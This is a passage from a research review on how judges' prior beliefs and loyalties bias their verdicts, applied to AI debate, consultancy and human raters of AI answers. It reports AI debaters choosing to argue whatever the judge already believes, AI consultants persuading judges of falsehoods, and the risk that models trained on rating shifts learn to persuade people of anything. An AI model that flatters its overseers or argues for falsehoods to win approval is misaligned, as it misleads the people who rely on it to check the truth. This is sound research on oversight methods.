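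In one study, 1,359 Germans judged whether 20 statements about climate and energy or migration and security were true. The correct answer suited the left on some statements and the right on others. For instance, it suits the right to accept the true claim that electric cars take more energy to produce than petrol ones, or to reject the false claim that German greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year. Each person's bias score compared their accuracy on the two kinds of statement. This score differs from b, but the two measures would be equal in size for a judge who is equally sensitive to truth on both sides and whose thresholds are equally far from the midpoint.

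Among the 1,005 participants who identified with one of the main parties, age and sex explained almost none of the variation in bias. Adding party raised the share explained to 28%, and adding values raised it to 47%. When Stolp and colleagues added values before party, values explained 44 percentage points and party added only 2. The values that mattered were sustainability, tradition and opposition to immigration.

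This appears to favour values over party, but the study measured values better than party. Stolp and colleagues used ten questions to measure values and only one for party. They placed the party answer on a five-point scale from left to right, which doesn't capture how attached people are to their party. Some of the values questions also come close to measuring beliefs. One was whether people worried about climate change, which depends partly on what they have learned about it. So values may predict bias so well partly because they reflect prior beliefs.

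Political knowledge and education were only weakly related to the size of the bias. That counts against the idea that biased people are simply ignorant, but not against the idea that they know different things. Stolp and colleagues say their design can't identify the mechanism.

*New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of how people respond to political fact-checks that challenge their views. Strategies for managing emotions did not narrow the divide between partisans, so if a motive is involved, it may not be a wish to avoid discomfort.

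### How much of the shift could be loyalty?

Thaler's result allows a rough estimate of how large a shift a motive could produce. His participants gave messages an average chance of about 57% of being true. Around that level, a gap of 9.1 points means that the odds they gave a welcome message were about 1.45 times the odds they gave an unwelcome one. Putting this ratio into the formula for an ideal judge's threshold gives:

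b = ln(1.45)/d′ ≈ 0.37/d′

The predicted shift is about 0.7 for judges with a d′ of just over 0.5. Two of the headline studies described earlier found that level of sensitivity among American partisans, with observed shifts of 0.66 and 0.80. The predicted shift falls to about 0.3 when d′ is 1.2. A modest motive could therefore account for most of the observed shift when truth is hard to recognise, but would matter much less when truth is easier to recognise.

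The estimate assumes that, apart from the motive, people weigh evidence as well as they can, which they probably don't. A small difference in priors would have the same effect, such as a judge expecting about 55% of congruent claims and 45% of incongruent ones to be true. So loyalty could be enough to explain the bias of real partisans, but the estimate doesn't establish that it is the main cause.

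None of the three designs fully separates loyalty from prior knowledge. Random teams rule out prior knowledge, but only for loyalty formed minutes earlier. Thaler's design rules it out for real parties, as long as people's stated medians are accurate to within a few percentage points. Payment rules it out only for the quarter or third of the bias that payment removes, and some of that may be insincere. Loyalty very probably contributes to the congruence shift, but nobody has yet measured its share among real partisans. Even a judge with no party may have learned most of what she knows from one side.

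## Do people with opposite beliefs move the same way when they hear an argument?

An argument can change a judge's belief without changing her verdict, whether her prior comes from loyalty or knowledge. Suppose one judge gives a true claim a 20% chance of being true, and another gives it 80%. Both hear a good argument for the claim and raise their estimates by ten points, to 30% and 90%. The argument has persuaded them equally, but the first judge still says the claim is false, so only the second gives the right verdict.

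The most prominent studies mostly measure what people believe after hearing an argument. To measure how much their beliefs change, researchers can ask people what they think before and after an argument, or compare randomly chosen people who read it with others who didn't.

Moving by the same number of percentage points isn't quite the same as responding equally to evidence. By Bayes' theorem, evidence strong enough to move the first judge from 20% to 30% should move the second only from 80% to 87%. Three independent arguments of that strength would move the first judge from 20% to 56% and change her verdict.

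### An op-ed on the flat tax

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that people on opposite sides of an issue usually move in the direction of an argument, and by similar amounts. He defends a weaker version of this claim, that arguments don't push people in the opposite direction, and not the strongest version, that an argument has exactly the same effect on everyone. Typical effects are small, around five percentage points for an op-ed or an advertisement, and a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. The theory covers facts and arguments but excludes group cues, which are messages about which groups support which positions.

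In one experiment, Coppock and his colleagues had some participants read a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. The participants were 860 people from Mechanical Turk and 518 policy professionals, such as political staff, journalists and lawyers. The table shows how much the op-ed raised support.

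| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

All four groups moved towards Paul's position, though the smallest effect could be due to chance. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats in both samples, although Coppock calls the movements similar. On Mechanical Turk, where the parties started a little over one point apart, the op-ed widened the gap by about 0.6 points, a change unlikely to be due to chance. After ten days, 80% of the effect remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats. The op-ed identified Paul as a Republican, which may have helped it persuade his own party, but Coppock thinks its arguments caused most of the effect.

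Coppock himself says the op-ed offered little strong evidence. The experiment is therefore encouraging about people's willingness to listen, but it doesn't show that they listen more to the truth. Truth has an advantage in changing minds only if arguments for true claims move people further than arguments for false ones, and a theory that the two parties move together doesn't settle that.

### The search for backfire

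A stronger form of resistance would be to believe something more firmly after reading evidence against it. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) tested this well-known result.

Wood and Porter gave more than 10,000 people factual corrections on 52 issues and found no consistent backfire. Flynn and Li, in a summary also called *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, note that people accepted corrections even when the false claim and the politician who made it matched their own politics. But Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism organisation, in an interview that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

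Guess and Coppock ran experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and none produced backfire. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) lists 15 studies that failed to find it, including one by Nyhan himself. Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students did become more extreme after reading arguments about affirmative action, but the study didn't compare them with a control group that read nothing.

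Coppock suspects that earlier theorists confused how people feel about a message with how it affects their opinions. If researchers had only asked the mayor's supporter how good she thought the report on his corruption was, they would have concluded that she rejected it, even though it changed her estimate.

The failure to find backfire doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, Andrew Little argues that theorists should never have expected motivated reasoning to cause backfire. In his models, it usually weakens the effect of evidence without reversing it. James Druckman adds that Coppock neither measured people's motives nor tried to change them. John Sides asks whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. That is a fair question about the flat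 tax results.

Kim's experiments, described earlier, are harder to reconcile with parallel persuasion. When she made partisans feel adversarial, they disagreed more after considering the same information. Parallel movement may therefore depend on people reading an argument in a fairly calm setting, as most survey participants do.

### Endorsements and party leaders

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest recent case of people moving in opposite directions. The paper covers ten experiments on COVID-19 with 85,191 Americans. In October 2020, before vaccines were available, the researchers asked people how likely they would be to get one. When they added that Donald Trump had endorsed the vaccine, the share who said they were likely to get it fell by 9 percentage points overall. Democrats became less willing and strong Republicans more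 willing. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a government scientist, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

Trump's endorsement contained no argument, so it falls outside Coppock's theory, but it may still have given Democrats information. The question described a vaccine that the government had approved through a fast-track process, and someone who distrusted Trump could have taken his support as a sign that he had rushed it. Loyalty also can't easily explain why endorsements by Barack Obama and Joe Biden the following spring lowered willingness to get vaccinated by about 10 points among people who were still unvaccinated, including Democrats.

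Guidance from a health agency, by contrast, changed opinion almost equally across the parties. In June 2021, telling people that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended masks only for the unvaccinated raised support for that policy by 6 points. In five experiments that gave people facts about the virus and vaccines, the effects also did not differ significantly by party. But Baxter-King and colleagues could rule out differences of ten points or more in only three of the five, and they count a message that has no effect on anyone as parallel movement.

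People often hear arguments alongside a party's position, so it matters whether knowing that position makes them stop listening. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this with 24 policy issues and 48 messages in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, more than 5,000 people who had voted for their party's candidate in 2020 gave opinions on five issues each in September 2021. Before each question, they saw their party leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither.

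Some Trump voters saw an argument citing a Senate report that waterboarding and similar techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of these voters also learned that Trump had endorsed the techniques. Across the issues, learning a leader's position changed people's views, often more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well whether or not people were told their leader's position. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the results and found that they held up.

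The effects of the leader's position and the argument seem to have added together. If a leader's position moves someone 8 points one way and an argument moves her 5 points back, she ends up 3 points closer to her leader than she began, even though the argument worked as well as it would have alone. Someone who saw only her final answer would think she had ignored the argument. The experiment did favor the arguments by stating the leader's position without the reasons that partisan media normally supply.

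Knowing more about a policy may weaken the leader's influence. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two large experiments in which information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, but thinking harder didn't. This fits the idea that people use a party's position partly as a substitute for facts they lack.

Party cues can have parallel effects if each party hears from its own messenger. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on attitudes to cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, hearing from a member of their own party instead of the other one raised support by 0.37 points among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats. Democrats remained about two points more favourable. Outside experiments, though, the parties usually hear different things. Sides points out that American public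 opinion often doesn't move in parallel, and Little replies that this could happen even if both parties respond to information the same way.

### Winning a debate online

Survey participants usually read only one side of an argument, but on debate.org, users argued against each other over several rounds and other users voted. For *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) collected 67,315 of these debates, with 198,759 votes. Voters said which side they agreed with before and after the debate. They also awarded points for conduct, spelling and grammar, sources and, most importantly, convincing arguments. Many had listed their politics, religion and views on issues such as abortion in their profiles.

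Durmus and Cardie trained simple statistical models on two tasks. In the first, one debater shared a voter's religious outlook and the other didn't, and the models predicted which of them had persuaded a voter who had changed position. In the second, one debater was liberal and the other conservative, and the models predicted which of them a liberal or conservative voter would give more points. Some models used how similar the voter's beliefs were to each debater's, some used features of the text, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, and some used both. The table shows how often the best model of each kind was right. The baseline always picks whichever side, for or against, won more often.

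| | Baseline | Beliefs | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed the voter's mind, religious debates | 56% | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| Who changed the voter's mind, all debates | 57% | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| Who got more points, political debates | 51% | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| Who got more points, all debates | 52% | 74% | 57% | 75% |

In political debates, knowing which debater shared a voter's politics gave the right prediction 80% of the time. A model that looks only at the text could not do as well, even if it replaced poor measures of argument quality, such as length and exclamation marks, with better ones. It has to make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, and these voters disagreed so often that even a perfect text-only model would be right only 75% of the time.

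Beliefs were much less useful for predicting who had changed a voter's mind. They beat the baseline by only 6 to 9 percentage points, compared with 22 to 29 for predicting the points voters awarded. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, since one concerns religion and the other politics. The mind-changing task also leaves out voters who kept their original position, whose beliefs should best predict their verdicts. Most of the debates had no agreed right answer, so the data can't show whether the better-supported side won.

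*Persuasion of the Undecided* (Longpré, Durmus and Cardie, 2019) examined votes by people who changed position on the same website, comparing 4,360 votes by people who had been undecided with 2,642 by people who switched sides. In both groups, the language of the debate predicted the winner about 67% of the time, compared with about 61% for information about the voter, including beliefs and gender. The baselines were 57% for the undecided and 59% for those who switched.

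Language may have done better in Longpré and colleagues' study than in the earlier one because they studied only voters who changed their minds, whereas the large advantage of beliefs in the earlier study came from predicting points. Longpré and colleagues suspect the reason is that they included debates on every topic, while the earlier study covered politics and religion. That seems less likely, because the earlier study also had results for all topics, and in those results beliefs were only slightly better than language at predicting who had changed a voter's mind.

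However, even undecided voters had leanings. The most useful information about them was how closely their views on other issues matched each debater's. Without it, the voter-based model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59%. A judge who says she has no opinion on a question may likewise have a leaning that affects her verdict.

### What a verdict leaves out

When a rater compares two AI answers, her verdict can hide the fact that arguments for true claims raise judges' confidence more than arguments for false ones. Suppose that arguments for true claims raise every judge's confidence in the claim by 10 percentage points, and arguments for false claims raise it by 4. Each judge says "true" if her confidence ends up above 50%.

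| Judge's prior | After an argument for a true claim | After an argument for a false claim | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 24% | "False" both times |
| 43% | 53% | 47% | Right both times |
| 80% | 90% | 84% | "True" both times |

True claims have the same 6-point advantage with all three judges, but it affects only the second judge's verdicts. The other two give the same answer whatever they hear, so if half the claims are true, they are right half the time. Only judges who start between 40% and 46% give verdicts that depend on whether the claim is true. They would make up 6% of a group whose priors were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a sharply divided group might have none.

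A developer could recover some of the lost information by asking raters how likely each answer is to be right, before and after they read the arguments. But a model trained to produce the largest change in these ratings might learn to persuade people of anything, since weak arguments move people too. Stronger arguments for the truth can also raise more judges' confidence in it above 50%, though not necessarily equally on both sides. Rahman and colleagues found that debate between AI systems improved on consultancy more for judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 than for sceptics.

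## AI debates before judges whose beliefs are known

In two experiments, people told researchers what they already believed and then judged AI debates. The comparison of mainstream judges and sceptics comes from one of these experiments. Both test the effect of beliefs much more than the effect of group loyalties.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims drawn from 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients, and another was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms.

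In each session, a judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident she was. She then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, writing comments or questions along the way, and answered again at the end. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every debater and consultant. It could cite web pages the researchers had collected, some accurate and some containing misinformation. The judge couldn't see these pages, so she had to rely on the arguments alone.

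The table shows how often judges were right before and after, in 448 sessions of each kind.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. It beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges but by only 5 among sceptics, because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate. Mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant, which was wrong about half the time, in 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice about COVID-19 are also slower to trust a confident AI system. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

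Some of debate's overall lead may come from differences between the judges. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, based on how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained their reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average than the consultancy judges and had more practice.

In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change and reported that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 was still 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably closer to 4.

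The two groups' first answers were almost equally accurate. If the claims had been about the main disagreements between sceptics and everyone else, the sceptics should have done much worse. Many of the claims were about questions on which neither group has much of a position, such as how long droplets stay in the air or whether men develop more antibodies than women. So the experiment is better evidence about judges who happen to be wrong about a particular fact than about judges who are defending their side.

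### Four cells from the consultancy sessions

Rahman and colleagues also report what happened when the consultant agreed or disagreed with the judge's first answer. These results can fill in the four cells described at the start, except that "congruent" now means the consultant's position matched the judge's own first answer, whatever her group believed. For example, if a sceptic first answered that hydroxychloroquine doesn't help, a consultant who said the same would count as congruent.

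The table shows how often judges held the consultant's position at the end, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| | Congruent truth | Congruent falsehood | Incongruent truth | Incongruent falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 89.6% (135) | 81.1% (90) | 74.7% (83) | 50.7% (140) |
| Mainstream | 91.2% (68) | 90.7% (43) | 77.5% (40) | 60.5% (76) |
| Sceptical | 88.1% (67) | 72.3% (47) | 72.1% (43) | 39.1% (64) |

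False claims that fit the judges' beliefs beat true claims that didn't by 6 points overall. The gap was 13 points among mainstream judges and practically zero among sceptics. With so few sessions, even the 13-point gap could be due to chance.

The comparison is at least fair. Judges in both cells began with the wrong answer, and the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, so the claims in the two cells should be about equally hard. One encouraging result is that truthful consultants changed mistaken judges' minds three times out of four, nearly as often as lying consultants kept such judges mistaken.

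The truth advantage was 8.5 points for congruent positions and 24 for incongruent ones. Pennycook and Rand found the reverse with headlines, but the difference here may mean little. The columns contain different claims, because judges tend to start out right on the easy ones and wrong on the hard ones. Acceptance of congruent positions was also so high that truth could raise it only a little. Converting the percentages to d′ gives 0.38 for congruent positions and 0.65 for incongruent ones, a difference well within chance for these numbers of sessions.

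The congruence shift is much clearer, at 0.73 against an average d′ of 0.51. Hubeny and colleagues found similar values (0.66 and 0.52) for American partisans reading political headlines. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the claims in the debates were harder and congruence meant something different. Judges had also committed to an answer only minutes before, and some may have stuck to it to avoid looking inconsistent. Still, the shift remained after three rounds of argument with a chance to ask questions.

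### What an opponent adds

This table shows how often judges who began right and judges who began wrong each ended up right, based on how many changed their answers.

| | Began right | Began wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, all judges | 69% | 46% |
| Debate, all judges | 85% | 45% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 64% | 42% |
| Debate, mainstream | 87% | 43% |
| Consultancy, sceptical | 75% | 49% |
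| Debate, sceptical | 83% | 46% |

Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from judges who were right to begin with. A lying consultant persuaded about half of those judges to abandon the correct answer, while in a debate an opponent would have given them a reason to keep it.

Debate judges were still wrong more often than not when the truth conflicted with their first answer. They were right in 45% of those cases, compared with 85% when the truth agreed with their first answer. With the consultancy values (d′ = 0.51, b = 0.73), the formula for a choice between two sides predicts 44% and 81%. The formula comes this close without accounting for rebuttals, so most of debate's benefit here may have come from simply hearing both sides. This conclusion is tentative because the debate judges were a selected group.

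Leaning toward their first answers can make judges slightly more accurate when those answers are usually right, as they were in these debates. The debate results imply a d′ of about 0.6 and a b of about 0.8. The judges were right 70% of the time, while a judge with the same d′ and no leaning would be right about 67% of the time. The leaning concentrated their mistakes on the claims they had initially got wrong.

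Judges' initial confidence also mattered. Among judges who began wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence in their first answer, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. A strong prior and pride in one's own opinion should both have this effect.

Judges also had a better idea of how much to trust their own answers after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives her answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

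### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, two with group discussion and three with single judges. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). For each topic they wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten narrower questions on which the false belief would lead to the wrong answer. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably say that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

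About half the participants in each experiment held the true general belief and half the false one. Each person judged only one session, so practice can't explain the results, though it might in the COVID-19 study. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
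| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Judges' accuracy improved significantly after debate (p = 0.028) but not after consultancy. However, the debate group happened to start below chance. If they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answers, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which is over half of the improvement. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy, but with roughly 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, chance could easily produce that gap.

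The middle row shows whether people learned something general. After reading a debate on 1970s policy, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had convinced her that supersonic airliners existed, she should do better on the new question too. Accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary debates, as Carro and colleagues had hoped, but it wasn't reliably above 50%.

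The percentages are consistent with 92 judges in the ordinary debates, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 were right afterward. At least 15 of the 54 who began wrong must have changed their minds. If more than half of the 54 had done so, at least 13 of the 38 who began right must have switched to the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues say debate corrected far more judges than it misled, so it probably corrected fewer than half of those who began wrong, as with COVID-19.

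These judges had little reason to care which answer was right, because topics such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft have little to do with political, religious or social loyalties. The experiment shows that debate can help people whose priors are mistaken, but not whether it would help people who want the wrong answer to be true. It is also weakened by its reliance on questions about facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and no outside experts checked the answers.

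Judges' confidence was again a guide to their accuracy, and a more useful one this time. Across debates with single judges and with groups, 61% of judges were right after debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could use only the confident verdicts, though this would mean discarding many others. But that would be risky on questions people feel strongly about, because the COVID-19 judges who were most confident in a wrong answer were also the hardest to correct.

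### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers want AI models to do some of the judging. Both teams therefore also gave AI models beliefs and had them judge debates.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human participants' age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. After debates, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

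Personas helped, which is odd because half of them were sceptics, and assigning a judge a sceptic's beliefs shouldn't make it more accurate than assigning it none. The personas may have changed something else about how the model approached the task.

Personas also didn't make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was supposed to imitate. It agreed with the human verdict 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were independent, so the persona judges shared few of their human counterparts' errors. Personas did raise agreement in consultancy, from 52% to 65%.

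Carro and colleagues used a blunter method, putting either the true or the false general belief into the judge model's instructions. The model then answered the narrower question before and after a debate. The table gives accuracy for three of the models. The "true belief" figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro follow from the averages, since half the judges had each belief.

| | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
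|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

After reading a debate in which one side argued for the truth, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further from the truth if they held a false belief and closer to it if they held a true one. The students in Lord and colleagues' study reported this kind of polarization in themselves.

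Gemini 2.5 Pro judges moved towards the truth whether they started with a true or a false belief, though four-fifths of those with a false belief were still wrong at the end. GPT-4o also improved overall, from 54% to 61%, when given beliefs, while Gemini 3 Flash barely changed.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its assigned belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. A likely reason is that every debate includes an argument for the assigned belief, whereas in half of all consultancies the judge hears only the case against it. Debates also gave the human COVID-19 judges support for their first answers, but this helped them keep correct answers without making them any more likely than consultancy did to keep wrong ones.

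Small open models did worst. When Gemma-3-4B had no assigned belief, its accuracy fell from 72% to 48% after debates, which is no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues tried several ways of giving such models beliefs, including personas and direct changes to the models' internal activity. The most effective combination made the models choose the answer that fitted the belief 79% of the time. With every method, debate then lowered their accuracy by 8 to 11 points on average.

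Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability to gain much from their arguments, and the small models may be too weak to follow or resist them. But GPT-5.2, which is hardly weaker than Claude Sonnet 4, was the only model without an assigned belief to improve significantly. Carro and colleagues call the idea tentative because they never varied the gap in ability on its own.

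### Is an assigned belief like a real one?

These results may be weak evidence about biased people. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the questions correctly when it had no assigned belief, so it had already learned most of the answers. When its instructions assigned it a false belief, it answered only 13% correctly, but it presumably still knew the answers and was playing someone who didn't. A person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed would have to learn the correct answer from the debate.

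The instructions also told the model both to answer authentically from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, and these requests could conflict. Carro and colleagues accept that some of the mixed results may come from how models balanced the two. A judge might have kept a false belief because it weighed the arguments badly or because it gave priority to staying in character.

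Assigned beliefs were also much more rigid than real ones. The models given a false belief were wrong on 83 to 96% of the narrower questions before the debate. The COVID-19 sceptics held quite a few false beliefs between them but were wrong on only about 40%, because people don't work out the consequences of everything they believe. This may also explain why the two teams' AI judges performed so differently. A persona's general views on vaccines and masks leave most narrower claims about COVID-19 open, while Carro and colleagues wrote the false beliefs they assigned so that each one implied the wrong answer.

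Motives are even harder to assign to a model. If told that it belongs to a party and would hate to see the party's mayor disgraced, a model might well judge stories about him as a partisan would, since its training data include a lot of partisan writing. But it would have no job or friends to lose. A shift in its verdicts would show that it can reproduce partisan judgment, but not whether people judge this way out of loyalty or because of what they know.

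The results still matter for people who use AI judges. A false assumption in a developer's instructions will make the judge's verdicts worse, whether or not the model "really" believes it. For two of the models above, adding a debate increased the damage.

### Debaters with beliefs of their own

Debating models can have leanings too, and much of the same team had studied these earlier in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). The researchers asked models for their opinions on subjective questions, where neither side is simply correct. They then told each model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with its opinion and let it choose which side to argue.

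The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. If debaters in a real system could pick their positions, both might choose whatever the judge already believed, and the judge would hear no opposing case. That would be worse than consultancy with a randomly assigned side, where the consultant disagrees with the judge some of the time. Both experiments with human judges avoided this by assigning sides.

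Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. On factual questions, this should help true claims if the models' beliefs are mostly correct, though it would hurt them wherever a model is mistaken. In pairwise comparisons, however, the arguments that went against the model's beliefs were rated higher in quality. Anyone who checks debates by rating the arguments therefore can't assume that the higher-rated argument is the more persuasive one.

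Speaking order also mattered, because the second debater had a clear advantage when debaters took turns. To avoid this, Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously, but in the COVID-19 debates one debater always wrote first. A judge's leaning is therefore only one of several factors besides truth that can decide a debate.

### Judges who had no stake

Debate has done better in some experiments where judges had no reason to favour either side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The table compares those results with those of the two experiments above. In the last two rows, the unaided figures are the judges' first answers.

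| | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Hidden text, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| COVID-19, human judges | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar science, human judges | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate raised human accuracy by 28 points when the text was hidden from judges, four times as much as with COVID-19. The judges' missing information probably explains more of this difference than their lack of prior beliefs. Someone who hasn't read a story has no opinion about what happened in it, but she also lacks facts that the debaters can supply. Carro and colleagues point out that when debaters have no such private information, debate has often done little better than asking the judge directly, even when the judge had no leaning.

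*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 write-up of experiments with AI judges on code, logic and mathematics, reports that debate helped most pairs of debater and judge but not the weakest pairs. Group loyalty doesn't affect whether a program runs correctly, so debate can fail for reasons other than bias.

A single advocate can also easily mislead judges without a stake. In the same experiments, a consultant who could argue at length led judges to accept far more false answers than debate did. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* is a small replication of the hidden-text study, with 40 trials of each kind, and allows a rough comparison with the COVID-19 judges. The table shows how often the judge ended up accepting the consultant's position.

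| | Consultant arguing for the truth | Consultant arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, replication | 97.5% | 67.5% |
| COVID-19, all judges | 84% | 63% |

False claims were about equally persuasive in both. True claims were less persuasive with COVID-19, mainly because judges who started out wrong accepted them only 75% of the time. This is consistent with mistaken priors reducing the truth's advantage, but a consultant who can draw on a hidden text can also prove a true answer more easily.

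To measure how much of the difference comes from the judges' beliefs, researchers would have to show the same debates to judges who lean towards the truth, away from it, and neither way. Testing loyalty would also require something like randomly assigning judges to teams before they read debates about those teams, as Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski did with statements about Spain and Greece.

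## Do the people who rate AI answers have a stake in them?

Rahman and colleagues chose debate judges based on their beliefs about COVID-19, but developers who collect preference data publish little about what their raters believe. Even a rater with strong beliefs has a stake only when the answers concern something she cares about. For example, her opinions on immigration give her no reason to prefer one bread recipe to another.

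### Who the raters are

The best-documented paid raters worked on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI found about 40 contractors through the freelance website Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI preferred candidates who agreed with its researchers at least roughly 75% of the time, both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the detailed instructions the contractors received on judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which OpenAI revised during the project.

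OpenAI surveyed these raters about their gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not their politics. An earlier survey of 21 raters, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), asked about the same characteristics and found that those raters were more likely to be White and American than the later group. Neither survey shows which claims would have been congruent with the raters' beliefs. The screening may also have narrowed the range of opinion among raters, since politics can affect which speech people find offensive.

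Developers have not become more open since then. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six model families from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most described the rating task clearly but gave few details about how the company chose and trained its raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

Specialists such as doctors and programmers also rate answers that lay people can't check. They have stronger prior beliefs about their own field than other raters do, and sometimes their reputations depend on those beliefs, like those of the parapsychologists and sceptics in Koehler's experiment.

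Public datasets provide more information about raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to AI models and rate the answers. Participants gave their religion and described their values in their own words. But as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the dataset doesn't record participants' positions on the issues they discussed.

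Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters in five countries, makes it easier to study individual raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that its median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and that at least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

On the website Chatbot Arena, volunteers put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Users of products such as ChatGPT can also rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

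### What the questions are about

Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant for two conversations about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. By design, about two-thirds of the conversations were on subjects in which participants were likely to have a stake. General-purpose datasets contain far fewer such conversations.

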